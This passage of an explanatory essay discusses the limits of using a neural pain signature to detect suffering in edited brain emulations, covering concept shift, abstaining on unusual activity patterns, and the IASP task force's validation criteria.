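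*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a related method from machine learning, in which researchers train one model on each group and look for the kinds of case where the two models' predictions differ most. Researchers could train a new signature on the edited copies and compare its weights with those of the original signature. If activity in the second region no longer varied with the ratings, that region's weight would drop towards zero. The comparison could show where the relation between brain activity and ratings had changed, but the weights would also change if the edit altered only the copy's honesty or choice of words.

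### Refusing to give a score

The simplest precaution is to give no score when a copy's brain activity looks unlike anything in the training data. The score itself is a poor way to detect this. After the second region's activity dropped to 0, painful heat scored 1.30, which looks normal because it falls between the original scores for warmth and painful heat. But the pattern of activity was abnormal. If the second region's activity is normally about 0.8 times the first's, activity of 1.5 in the first region should come with about 1.2 in the second, not 0.

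*Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) recommends watching for unusual inputs as an early sign that their relation to the outcome may have changed, especially when labels arrive late or not at all. In an edited emulation, this check can raise a false alarm when an edit produces unusual activity without changing feelings. It can also miss edits that leave activity in the signature's voxels ordinary, such as one that creates new distress in another region or one that cuts the pathway from feelings to report.

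Refusing to score unusual brains would also exclude many of the copies we most want to test, because edits are meant to change the brain. We learn nothing about a copy's distress from a refusal, so if 10% of variants were suffering, we should still put its chance of suffering at around 10%, or higher if the edit affected circuits linked to pain. An owner who counted every refusal as a pass would do more harm than one who never used the signature.

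### Applying the task force's criteria to edited copies

The IASP task force wrote its seven criteria for people with chronic pain, but most of them apply directly to emulations. Engineers could meet some more easily than a hospital can. They could define the measure exactly (criterion 1) and run an identical procedure on every copy (criterion 3). They could also get better support from other methods (criterion 6), because they could silence any circuit and restart from the same saved state. Criterion 4 requires controls, which would have to include tests before and after each edit.

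Criterion 5, diagnostic accuracy, is much harder to meet. To measure sensitivity, researchers need a group of edited copies that they know to be suffering. They could identify such a group by asking the copies, provided the edit left the circuits for noticing and reporting feelings intact. If the edit may have damaged those circuits, any estimate of sensitivity would depend on the copies' behaviour, and the edit may also have changed how that behaviour relates to what they feel.

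Criterion 7 requires separate proof for each kind of patient, and Davis and colleagues want a reference database showing how results vary with factors such as age, sex and health. For emulations, each edit and each combination of edits would need its own entry in that database, because two edits that don't hide distress separately might do so together. Twenty optional edits allow more than a million combinations. Researchers could test only a small fraction of these, and every test would mean trying to cause pain in a copy that might be able to feel it.
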